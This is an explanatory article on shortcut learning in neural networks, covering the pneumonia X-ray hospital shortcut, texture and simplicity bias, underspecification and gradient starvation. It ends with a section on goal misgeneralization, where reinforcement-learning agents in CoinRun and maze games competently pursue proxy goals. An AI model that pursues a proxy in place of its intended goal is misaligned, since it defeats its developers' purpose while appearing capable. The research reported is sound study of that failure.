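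Failure on a test therefore needs as much scrutiny as success. For example, ResNet-50 may have scored poorly on line drawings because they were unfamiliar input.

Millière and Rathkopf also object to "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a strategy must lack generality if it differs from the human one. A network that adds numbers by an unusual but general method can add, unlike one that looks up memorised sums. Their objection is compatible with the 2020 definition, under which a non-human rule isn't a shortcut if it works wherever the intended rule does. But it counts against treating a difference from people, such as low error consistency, as sufficient evidence of a shortcut.

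### How to design a test

Geirhos and colleagues give three conditions for a good out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test. The test examples must clearly differ from the training data. The test must have a well-defined intended solution, which rules out testing a photograph classifier on white noise, since white noise has no correct label. Most current models should struggle with the test.

The last condition means that a good test doesn't stay good. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common-sense reasoning in language, was meant to be free of shortcuts. Language models later did suspiciously well on it, and closer inspection revealed more shortcuts than its designers had expected.

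The cue-conflict images are among the paper's recommended benchmarks, but they don't clearly meet the condition about an intended solution. The Tübingen researchers told their participants that there was no right or wrong answer. The images show which cue a network follows, but they can't show that texture is the wrong one unless someone first decides that a cat with elephant skin should be classified as a cat.

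The paper's most important recommendation is to make out-of-distribution tests routine. It also recommends looking for common causes behind failures in different fields, being careful about crediting machines with high-level abilities, and studying what makes a solution easy to learn. The journal version, unlike the preprint, also recommends asking whether a task should be solved at all. For example, a network might predict credit scores accurately from sensitive demographic information, and that accuracy would make a harmful task look reasonable.

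An o.o.d. test requires some idea of what to change, and much of the later research is about finding candidates. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* sorts the methods into four families:

- Some methods use the fact that shortcuts are often easy to learn. If a deliberately weak model gets most examples right, the ones it gets wrong may be those in which the shortcut is missing.
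- Others alter the input and measure the effect, for example by removing artefacts from a recording.
- Explanation methods produce maps of the parts of a picture that influenced the answer, and an expert judges whether those parts make sense.
- Causal methods try to work out which features actually bring about the outcome.

These methods work best together. A map can suggest that a network uses a label in the corner of a scan, but altering the label is a more direct test. *UNMASK* (2026) combines the two steps for text classifiers. A language model reads training examples without their class labels, proposes surface patterns that might serve as shortcuts, and writes each one as a true-or-false rule that a computer can check on any text. Testing the classifier on edited versions of the texts then shows whether it depends on the pattern.

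### The hospital in the X-ray

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known case outside object recognition. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia was recorded in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans but only 1.2% of the NIH scans. A neural network trained on both could therefore do well by recognising the hospital.

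They scored networks by AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH scans reached 0.931 on new scans from the two combined, but only 0.815 on scans from Indiana. Ranking the combined scans by hospital alone, without using the images, gave 0.861. This works because Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the scans with pneumonia, while the NIH supplied about 80% of those without.

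Zech and colleagues tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible by building five training sets of 20,000 patients each. Every set had equal numbers of patients from the two hospitals and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the researchers varied how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
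|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When disease rates were equal across the training hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as it did at those hospitals. The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the network scored at the training hospitals and the worse it scored in Indiana. This is strong evidence for a shortcut because the researchers changed how strongly the hospital predicted the disease, and the network's behaviour changed as a result.

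The 2020 paper slightly oversimplifies this case. It describes a model that learned to identify hospitals, for example by a metal token that technicians place on the patient, "without learning much about pneumonia at all". But the hospitals were identified by a separate network trained for that task, which was right for more than 99.9% of scans from Mount Sinai and the NIH. The token wasn't necessary, since most individual regions of an NIH scan were enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

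The pneumonia network had also learned something about pneumonia. When it was tested within a single hospital, where recognising the hospital doesn't help, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Smaller shortcuts may have raised even these figures, because another network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient scans from its emergency scans every time, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. The emergency department's machines stored their images with inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the scans by hand.

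### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Medical imaging still provides some of the clearest cases of shortcut learning. Dawood, Branson and colleagues studied networks that predict a tumour's genetic features from microscope images, which would be faster and cheaper than a molecular test. They found that these features depend strongly on each other in the training data, so a network can't isolate the effect of any one of them (*Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, 2026).

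The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* describes a study of more than 8,000 patient samples across four types of cancer. For example, mutations in the gene BRAF often occur together with a broader kind of genetic instability, so a network can learn to predict the mutation from signs of the instability. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers looked only at tumours with the instability, or only at high-grade tumours. For some tasks, the networks scored just over 80%, compared with about 75% for a simple baseline, the tumour grade that pathologists already assign.

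This test doesn't require artificial images or data from new hospitals. If the suspected cue is the same for every patient in a group, a model can't use it to tell those patients apart, so any remaining accuracy must come from something else.

Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) created *SpurBreast*, a dataset of breast MRI scans for studying such problems. They examined more than 100 features of patients, devices and scanning procedures, and found that the two dominant potential shortcuts were the strength of the scanner's magnet and the orientation of the image, which are both unrelated to whether a patient has cancer.

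*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models can take a shortcut by associating particular sentence structures with particular subject areas, and that they do worse when a familiar structure appears in a different area. The evidence is weaker for GPT-4o and Llama 4, because the researchers couldn't confirm what data these models had trained on. They also didn't test reasoning models, so the finding may not hold for the models of late 2026.

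A similar doubt applies to improvements from extra training. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) points out that training language models on artificial problems about cause and effect can greatly raise their accuracy, but that earlier work had not checked whether the models learned to reason or found a shortcut in the problems.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 vision-language models on questions about pictures, using 124 validated misleading patterns. Even the best models of the time often followed the patterns. Training on artificial examples helped the models resist new patterns but lowered their overall performance. Training CNNs to favour shape likewise often lowered their accuracy on ordinary photographs, since a cue that misleads in rare cases may be useful in most others.

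### Who decides what is intended?

The intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", as Geirhos and colleagues put it. In a common example, networks learn to classify photographs of land birds and water birds by the background, because most of the water birds are in front of water. This is a shortcut if the task is to classify the birds by their appearance. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that it would be the correct solution if the task were to classify them by habitat, and the bird's appearance would then be the misleading cue.

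Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined how 287 papers justify calling a correlation "spurious", a term that researchers often use for the cue behind a shortcut. In statistics, the word means that the correlation isn't causal, but only 12 of the papers relied on this meaning. The others gave one or more of four reasons:

| Why the correlation is bad | Papers |
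|---|---|
| It doesn't hold for new data | 126 |
| It isn't relevant to the task | 104 |
| It causes harm | 80 |
| A person wouldn't use it | 53 |

In the pneumonia case, all four reasons apply. A metal token is irrelevant to the disease and useless at other hospitals, a doctor wouldn't base a diagnosis on it, and patients could suffer if a network did.

Zech and colleagues discuss another case, in which not all of these reasons apply. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a tube, and a network might learn to detect the tube. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for finding shortcuts in medical imaging, lists this as a documented example. The cue would work at any hospital that treats patients this way, and a doctor who saw the tube would draw the same conclusion. But the network would miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

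This means that collecting data from more places is not always enough to find a shortcut. The network would pass a test at every new hospital as long as most of the patients had already received treatment. To expose the shortcut, someone has to realise that the tool is for untreated patients and test it on them. Bell and Wang argue more generally that no rule can work on every kind of data, so researchers must specify which kinds matter, and they rarely do.

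The objection shows that a shortcut is always relative to a purpose, but that doesn't make the concept arbitrary. Once a hospital decides it wants to find untreated collapsed lungs, an experiment can determine whether a network relies on chest tubes.

### Does the term cover too much?

Geirhos and colleagues apply the word "shortcut" to biased hiring software, networks fooled by invisible changes to pixels, robots that work only in simulation, and game-playing programs that exploit a flawed reward. They qualify some of these claims, writing that shortcuts explain some but not all unfair decisions, and at least part of why invisible changes fool networks. Still, a term this broad may explain little about any one case.

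The definition is also too broad. Suppose a network recognises cats by their shape, as its designers wanted, but fails in thick fog where a person would still see the cat. Its rule passes the i.i.d. test but fails an o.o.d. test that people pass using the intended rule. The 2020 definition counts this as a shortcut, even though the network uses the intended cue and may just be bad at detecting faint contours.

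A narrower definition avoids this. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* divides input features into those that are relevant to the task and those that aren't, and defines a shortcut as a model basing its decision on an irrelevant feature that is correlated with the answer. Researchers must then name the feature and show that the model uses it, as Zech and colleagues did by varying the pneumonia rates, because a drop in accuracy isn't enough. Other papers use a causal definition, including *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026), a benchmark study with a corresponding author in Tübingen. The field still has no agreed formal definition, according to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026).

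### Is texture a shortcut?

Under the narrower definition, texture bias is a doubtful example of a shortcut. Fur is part of a cat, whereas grass isn't part of a cow and a metal token isn't part of a lung disease. For some categories, such as dog breeds or fields seen from the air, texture may be a better cue than shape. Relying on texture also works for most photographs a network is likely to receive, since real cats don't have elephant skin.

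Bell and Wang found four reasons, and the one that best fits texture bias is that people don't recognise objects by texture. They quote the 2020 paper's remarks on texture as an example. But the same paper concedes that matching the human rule isn't always the aim, since people may want a machine to do better than they do, for instance in medicine.

There is more reason to call texture a shortcut when a network must recognise sketches, silhouettes or toys, which keep an object's shape but have the wrong texture or none. A designer who needs the network to handle such images has good reason to treat shape as the intended cue. If the network only has to sort ordinary holiday photographs, recognising cats by their fur may be what it should do.

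## Why does a network learn one predictive feature rather than another?

A network tends to learn whichever predictive feature reduces its training error fastest. Once that feature predicts the labels well, little error remains to drive the learning of other features. Most researchers accept this rough explanation, but they use different measures of how easy a feature is to learn and disagree about how much the choice of feature depends on chance.

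Geirhos and colleagues wrote in 2020 that deep networks "always learn the easiest possible solution". The claim explains nothing if "easiest" means whatever the network ends up learning. Explaining texture bias this way requires measuring how easy fur and outlines are to learn, independently of which one the network uses. Geirhos and colleagues left that measurement to later research but indicated where to look.

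### Four sources of inductive bias

Geirhos and colleagues trace the ease of learning a solution to four sources, which together make up the inductive bias:

- **Architecture.** A CNN can't easily learn a rule based on location, unlike the fully connected network in the star-and-moon example.
- **Training data.** ResNet-50 learns to favour shape when it trains on Stylized-ImageNet.
- **Loss function.** Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. A modified loss can force it to use all the available information.
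- **Optimiser.** Large learning rates, which change the weights in large steps, favour simple patterns that many examples share. Small ones make it easier to learn complex patterns and to memorise single examples.

### A case with two features

A very small classifier is enough to show how a preference can arise between two equally reliable features. Suppose the label y is +1 for a cat and −1 for an elephant, and each picture consists of two numbers, one for the fur or skin (x₁ = 3y) and one for the outline (x₂ = 1y). Both predict the label perfectly. Logistic regression, a simple classifier trained with cross-entropy, gives each number a weight and adds them up:

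score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

A positive score means "cat". The margin m is the score multiplied by y, so it is positive when the answer is right. Here m = 3w₁ + w₂ for every picture, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). Gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, changes the weights at these rates:

dw₁/dt = 3 / (1 + e^m)

dw₂/dt = 1 / (1 + e^m)

The fur weight always grows three times as fast as the outline weight. If both start at zero, w₁ stays equal to 3w₂, so the fur contributes 3w₁ = 9w₂ to the margin and the outline contributes w₂. The fur makes up nine tenths of the margin because both the feature and its weight are three times as large. A cat with elephant skin has x₁ = −3 and x₂ = 1. Its score is −9w₂ + w₂ = −8w₂, so the classifier labels it an elephant.

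The term 1 / (1 + e^m) is the probability that the classifier still gives to the wrong label. It starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.007 when m reaches 5, so both weights then grow about 75 times more slowly than at the start. By that point w₂ is only 0.5, whereas without the fur it would have had to reach 5 for the same margin. The fur has therefore cut what the classifier learns about the outline to a tenth, although the outline is just as reliable as before.

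Weights of 0 and 5 would fit the labels equally well, so the labels don't explain a preference for the fur. But cross-entropy training tends towards the classifier with the largest margin for the size of its weights, a theoretical result cited in *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026). This favours large features because they give more margin for the same weight.

### Predictivity and availability

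*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is the probability that the feature's sign matches the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract and use the feature. In the example above, fur and outline are equally predictive, but fur is more available.

To vary a feature's predictiveness and availability independently, the researchers generated data from two hidden features mixed into 100 input numbers. The "core" feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the "shortcut" feature matched it no more often than that. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a constant, or made the core feature less available by passing it through extra nonlinear transformations. Some use of the shortcut is sensible, because two imperfect features can predict the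 label better than one. They therefore measured shortcut bias as a network's reliance on the shortcut minus that of a statistically optimal classifier, on a scale from −1 to 1.

When two features were equally predictive, networks relied too much on the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they favoured the more available feature even when it was less predictive. One network illustrated in the paper had a shortcut bias of 0.53. The bias grew with depth and was larger in networks with nonlinear units, such as ReLUs (which replace negative values with zero), than in purely linear ones.

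Their theory gives a rule for this trade-off in a very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer. Let a be a feature's amplification and μ the distance of each class's average from zero, which rises with predictivity. The network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when:

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

A predictivity of 90% corresponds to a μ of 1.28, and 85% to 1.04. By this rule, a network relies more on a shortcut that is right 85% of the time than on a core feature that is right 90% of the time once the shortcut is about 1.24 times as large. The derivation relies on several approximations, including very little variation within each class, so this is only a rough threshold.

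Hermann and colleagues also proved that linear networks have no availability bias. This is compatible with the fur example, where a linear classifier strongly favours the larger feature, because their theorem concerns how the learned function changes when one rescales a feature, not each feature's share of the decision. Their experiments also used imperfect features, for which one weighting is statistically best. If a feature is made three times as large, a linear model can still reach that weighting by giving the feature a third of the weight. In the fur example, many weightings fit perfectly, so the features' sizes determine which one the classifier learns.

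The same pattern appeared in images. The researchers trained ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. The network relied more on the circle as they made it larger, and when the circle was four times the size of the square, the network relied on it more than on the square even when it was less predictive. They then used photographs of land and water birds in which the bird was 99% predictive. As they made the background more predictive, the network's accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell much further than an optimal classifier's would have. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or turning the background grey made the network rely more on the bird.

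This suggests one reason texture is easy to learn, since a cat's fur usually covers far more pixels than its outline. It also fits the finding that fading the textured background of cue-conflict images weakens texture bias.

### Gradient starvation and blocking

In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) used the term "gradient starvation" for the kind of fading gradient seen in the fur example, and described how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) developed the idea into a theory in *Gradient Starvation*. They proved that, for a very wide network trained on two classes, with two coupled features of unequal strength, strengthening the stronger feature lowers the network's final response to the weaker one.

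They also proposed spectral decoupling, a remedy that penalises large output scores instead of large weights, so that a network gains less from growing more confident based on one feature. They tested it by training networks to sort coloured digits into 0–4 and 5–9. The colour matched the label 80% to 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey digits. The decoupled network still used colour, but it had also learned the digits' shapes.

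This test poses a problem besides starvation. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them, and colour was the better predictor in training. Pezeshki and colleagues tuned both their own method and the rival methods with access to the test data.

Their second test is closer to ordinary image recognition. A ResNet-50 had to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, only 0.85% of which showed blond men. Standard training reached 94.6% accuracy overall but only 40.4% on blond men, the hardest group. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy on blond men to 83.2% and lowered overall accuracy to 91.6%.

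Starvation can also be useful, because failing to learn weaker features may protect a network from overfitting if the strongest feature remains predictive in new situations.

The blocking effect in animal learning is similar. The psychologist Leon Kamin, who described it in the 1960s, explained it by surprise. Once a light predicts food, the food no longer surprises the animal, so the animal learns nothing about a second signal added to the light. In logistic regression, the probability the model assigns to the wrong label corresponds to surprise, and the weight updates shrink as it falls.

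In blocking, though, the experimenter decides which signal comes first, whereas a network usually receives all its features at once and learns some of them faster. Order can matter for a classifier too. Suppose the classifier above trains on the outline alone until m reaches 5, and only then gets the fur. The error is now so small that training would have to continue for about 50 times as long as the first stage before the fur outweighed the outline when the two conflicted, even though the fur is the larger feature. This may partly explain why networks trained on the developmental visual diet, with little texture early in training, still favoured shape later.

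### Simplicity

A feature can also be hard to learn because of the form of the rule it requires. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that separates the classes as well as possible. One cut is enough if all cats have positive values and all elephants negative ones, but it takes four if cats and elephants alternate in five bands.

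In one experiment, networks trained on data with 50 features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. One feature separated the classes with a single threshold, while the other 49 each needed four. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, but scrambling all 49 others made no difference. A second experiment used pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard CNNs relied entirely on the digit, even though one of them, GoogLeNet, could distinguish the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

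In another experiment, simplicity bias lowered accuracy even on an i.i.d. test. The simple feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while each complex feature could predict all of them. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95%, although they reached 100% when the researchers removed it. Gradient starvation doesn't fully explain this, because the simple feature got some examples wrong, and a network could have learned the complex features from those errors. The networks scored at least 98% on the training data, so they had apparently memorised many of those examples instead.

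These results come from artificial data. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers use such data because "feature" has no general, rigorous definition. The finding that the networks learned nothing from the photographs is also in some doubt. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returned to the digits and vehicles and reports that the vehicles do appear in the strongest components of what networks learn. The two findings can both be true if a network represents a feature without using it to answer, much as AlexNet's inner layers carried more information about shape than its answers revealed.

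Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, measured simplicity differently, by the number of weights a network needs to learn a cue when no other cue is available. In their pictures of simple objects, colour, size, shape and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. A small ResNet needed about 1,200 weights to learn colour, 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape, and even 273,000 weren't enough for orientation. When all four cues were available, the ResNet favoured them in the same order. A fully connected network and a vision transformer relied on colour almost exclusively, and the preference for colour held across ten random starts.

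Ritter and colleagues had found the opposite order in ImageNet networks, which favour shape over colour. The results probably differ because colour is a poor predictor of many ImageNet classes (cars, for example, come in many colours), whereas Scimeca and colleagues had made it a perfect predictor.

One explanation for networks' preference for simple cues is that far more settings of a network's weights produce a simple rule than a complex one, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule. A competing explanation is based on gradients. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes work that supports the first explanation by finding that ReLU networks favour simple functions even with random weights, before any training.

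The two explanations are compatible, and both apply to the fur example. If one draws the two weights at random from the same bell curve around zero and keeps the pairs that classify the training pictures correctly, about 80% of those pairs classify by fur when the two features conflict. Gradient flow starting from zero always produces a pair that does so.

### When the random seed decides

The "always" in the 2020 claim is not literally true, because retraining a network on the same data often produces a different rule. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on an i.i.d. test. Such models may behave differently outside that test, and arbitrary details of training determine which one the developers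 get.

The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices in training. They tested the copies on ordinary photographs, strongly corrupted ones, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across copies (percentage points) |
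|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 |

The copies were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but their accuracy on pixelated pictures varied more than 20 times as much. A copy's ImageNet score was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted pictures.

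These scores don't show which features the copies used, but an experiment with the language model BERT gives more direct evidence that copies can learn different shortcuts. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions to judge how similar two sentences are, and measured how strongly each version's associations between gender and occupation correlated with US employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although all the versions did about equally well on the standard test.

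The fur classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose the weights start at −1 for fur and 3 for outline instead of at zero. The margin m again starts at 0 and grows as before, so the two classifiers behave identically on ordinary pictures. But when m reaches 5, the weights are 0.5 for fur and 3.5 for outline. The outline contributes 3.5 to the margin and the fur 1.5, so the classifier labels a cat with elephant skin as a cat.

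D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict between the training data and the intended rule. Surgeons sometimes mark suspicious skin lesions with ink, and the mark may reflect information that the rest of the photograph lacks. If it does, the most accurate network on such data has to use the ink, and retraining with another seed won't help. When the problem is underspecification, the intended rule would score just as well as the shortcut, so better training could select it without losing i.i.d. accuracy.

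The stable preference for colour is largely compatible with the variation between ResNet-50s. A network learns a cue that is far easier than the others from almost any starting point, but small random differences can determine which cue it learns when several are about equally easy.

### The amount of data and the architecture

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that which feature a network learns also depends on how much data it has. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. For N training examples, the cost of a rule in bits is:

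cost = length of the rule + N × excess bits per example

The excess is the number of bits that a rule's imperfect predictions add to the description. Suppose a background rule takes 100 bits to describe and adds 0.5 bits per example, while a rule based on the animal takes 1,100 bits and adds 0.1. The background rule gives the shorter total description with fewer than 2,500 examples, and the animal rule does with more. Marty and colleagues tested predictions like this on coloured digits with small watermarks and found that networks switched features in the predicted order.

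A larger dataset can remove a shortcut only if the intended rule predicts the training labels better than the shortcut does. If stars and moons always appear in their usual corners, a rule based on location makes no errors, and a million more such pictures won't change that. More data can also do harm by making it worthwhile to learn a complicated clue, such as a large set of watermarks, that works only in the places the data came from.

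The experiment by Shah and colleagues is harder to fit into this account. Their networks had enough data to learn complex features that predicted the label perfectly, but they kept using a simple feature that predicted it imperfectly. An ideal compressor would compare every rule, whereas gradient descent can only reach a new rule by gradually changing the current one.

Texture is not always the easier feature to learn. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) examined tasks that depend on texture and found that networks often relied on a few coarse patterns of light and dark as a shortcut, neglecting the fine texture that predicted the labels better.

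Architectures also differ in which features they learn easily. Paren trained transformers and simple fully connected networks on parity problems, in which the label depends on whether a hidden subset of the inputs contains an odd or even number of ones. Adding inputs makes the subset harder to find, so Paren could set each feature's availability as well as its predictivity. The transformers coped better with unreliable features but struggled to learn complex ones, even with plenty of data. The fully connected networks had the opposite strengths. But the transformers had about 35 times as many weights and used different training settings, so architecture may not be the only cause.

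## What happened when agents were trained on goals that had a proxy?

In the best-known experiments, agents kept the skills they had learned but used them to pursue the proxy. Researchers trained them by reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries actions in an environment and receives a number (the reward) that measures how well it is doing. The training algorithm then changes the agent to make actions that lead to more reward more likely.

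Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, using simple video games (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). Lee Sharkey, one of the three joint first authors, was then at the University of Tübingen.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. A program generates new levels, so the agent can't memorise a sequence of moves and has to learn to jump and dodge. In the 100,000 training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Going for the coin and going right therefore earned the same reward.

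Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It sometimes hit the coin on the way, so they worked out how often an agent would do so by accident if the coin were invisible. Their agent missed the coin less often than that, which suggests that the coin still had some influence. But when Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment, their agent scored almost the same whether the coin was visible or not. (This is a different group from the Shah and colleagues who studied simplicity bias.)

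The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end rather than just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall".

The training method, PPO, uses an actor to choose moves and a critic to estimate how much reward is still to come. The wall did affect the critic's estimates, which were highest just before it, while a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The actor and the critic had thus learned different proxies from the same reward.

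When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the end of the level instead of the coin much less often. A reader of *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an early account of the work, put the reduction at about two thirds. Shah and colleagues got a similar improvement by placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each level. Their agent then found coins anywhere in a level, even where it had never seen one.

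The coin has become the standard illustration of the problem, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to explain goal misgeneralization.

### Cheese, keys and chests

In the second game, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When Langosco and colleagues put it somewhere else, the mouse still went to that corner.

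They also tried placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner, which made the corner an unreliable guide. More variety helped here too, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

The third game has keys and chests. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game showed in a corner of the screen.

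Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that the agent learned more easily from keys because it came across them more often than it earned a reward. Unlike the coin's position, keys were never a perfect proxy, because collecting them earned nothing unless the agent also opened chests.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports something similar in a language model moving through a grid. The model tended to move towards objects that looked like goals, such as keys, even when they had no use. The paper suggests this happened because the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

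### A definition in symbols

An agent that walks into a wall until time runs out also gets a low reward. Langosco and colleagues call this a capability failure and wanted a definition that separates it from the failure of the mouse that walks competently to the wrong corner.

They start from a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in one run of the game, and compare two explanations of it. On the first, the trajectory comes from an "agent", something that acts to gain some reward R. On the second, it comes from a "device", something that follows a fixed rule d without aiming at anything. Nobody knows in advance which reward or which rule is involved, so each explanation averages over all the candidates, weighted by how plausible they are beforehand (η):

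p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

A system shows goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average over its trajectories there:

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

The system does badly at the intended goal, but its behaviour looks more like pursuing some goal than following a fixed routine.

They checked the definition on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, where the possible goals are simply the squares. The last column of the table gives the probability that an agent, rather than a device, produced the path:

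| Path through the grid | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, reached by the shortest way | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, shortest way to the old place | 0.9999 |
| Random wandering from an unfamiliar start | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, shortest way to the new place | 0.9999 |

The definition sorts these paths correctly, but this is an easy test because the researchers scripted the paths to represent each kind of behaviour. In larger environments, the sums quickly become impossible to compute, and it is hard to say beforehand which goals are plausible. For CoinRun and the mazes, the evidence for a misgeneralized goal comes from watching what the agents did.

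Langosco and colleagues also give two conditions that are necessary for goal misgeneralization:

1. The training environment is varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work elsewhere.
2. Some proxy reward R′ correlates with the intended reward R in training but much less, or negatively, in the new environment.

Both conditions are easy to meet, since most real tasks require varied training and offer many proxies. But even when both are met, an agent may still learn the intended goal rather than a proxy. Which one it learns depends mostly on its inductive bias.

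### How often must the goal and the proxy differ in training?

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define the problem through the training levels instead of the agent's behaviour. A level is non-distinguishing if every best way of pursuing the proxy is also a best way of pursuing the true goal, as in a maze with the cheese in the usual corner. Training on such a level can never discourage an agent from pursuing the proxy. A level is distinguishing if some best way of pursuing the proxy earns clearly less of the true reward.

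Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and suppose that the reward for a level is between 0 and 1. Training is never perfect, so suppose it stops once the agent's average reward is within ε of the best possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if

α ≤ ε

then an agent that fully pursues the proxy can pass. The reason is simple. If 2% of the levels are distinguishing, a mouse that fails on every one of them loses at most 0.02 of its average reward. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible score can't rule that mouse out.

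*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a related proof for the case in which the two goals have exactly the same best policies everywhere in training. Both theorems show that an agent may end up with the proxy, but they don't establish how likely this is because they don't model inductive bias.

Experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the 2% found in CoinRun is not a general rule. The researchers built three mazes similar to those of Langosco and colleagues and varied α, the share of training levels that were distinguishing. In two of them, one with cheese in a corner and one with keys and chests, agents kept misgeneralizing until α reached about 10%. In the third, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough.

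They also tested a remedy based on regret, the gap between the reward an agent earns on a level and the most it could have earned there. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret only on levels where the cheese has moved, so a training program that selects high-regret levels will show it more of them. In the cheese-in-the-corner maze, this prevented the failure even when only 1% of the levels in the original supply distinguished the goal from the proxy.

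The method requires a good estimate of the most an agent could have earned. With keys and chests, one version used the best score so far as its estimate. That estimate was often too low, and this version did worse than ordinary training. Versions that computed the true maximum were much more reliable, but the true maximum can be computed only in simple games.

### A cue-conflict test for agents

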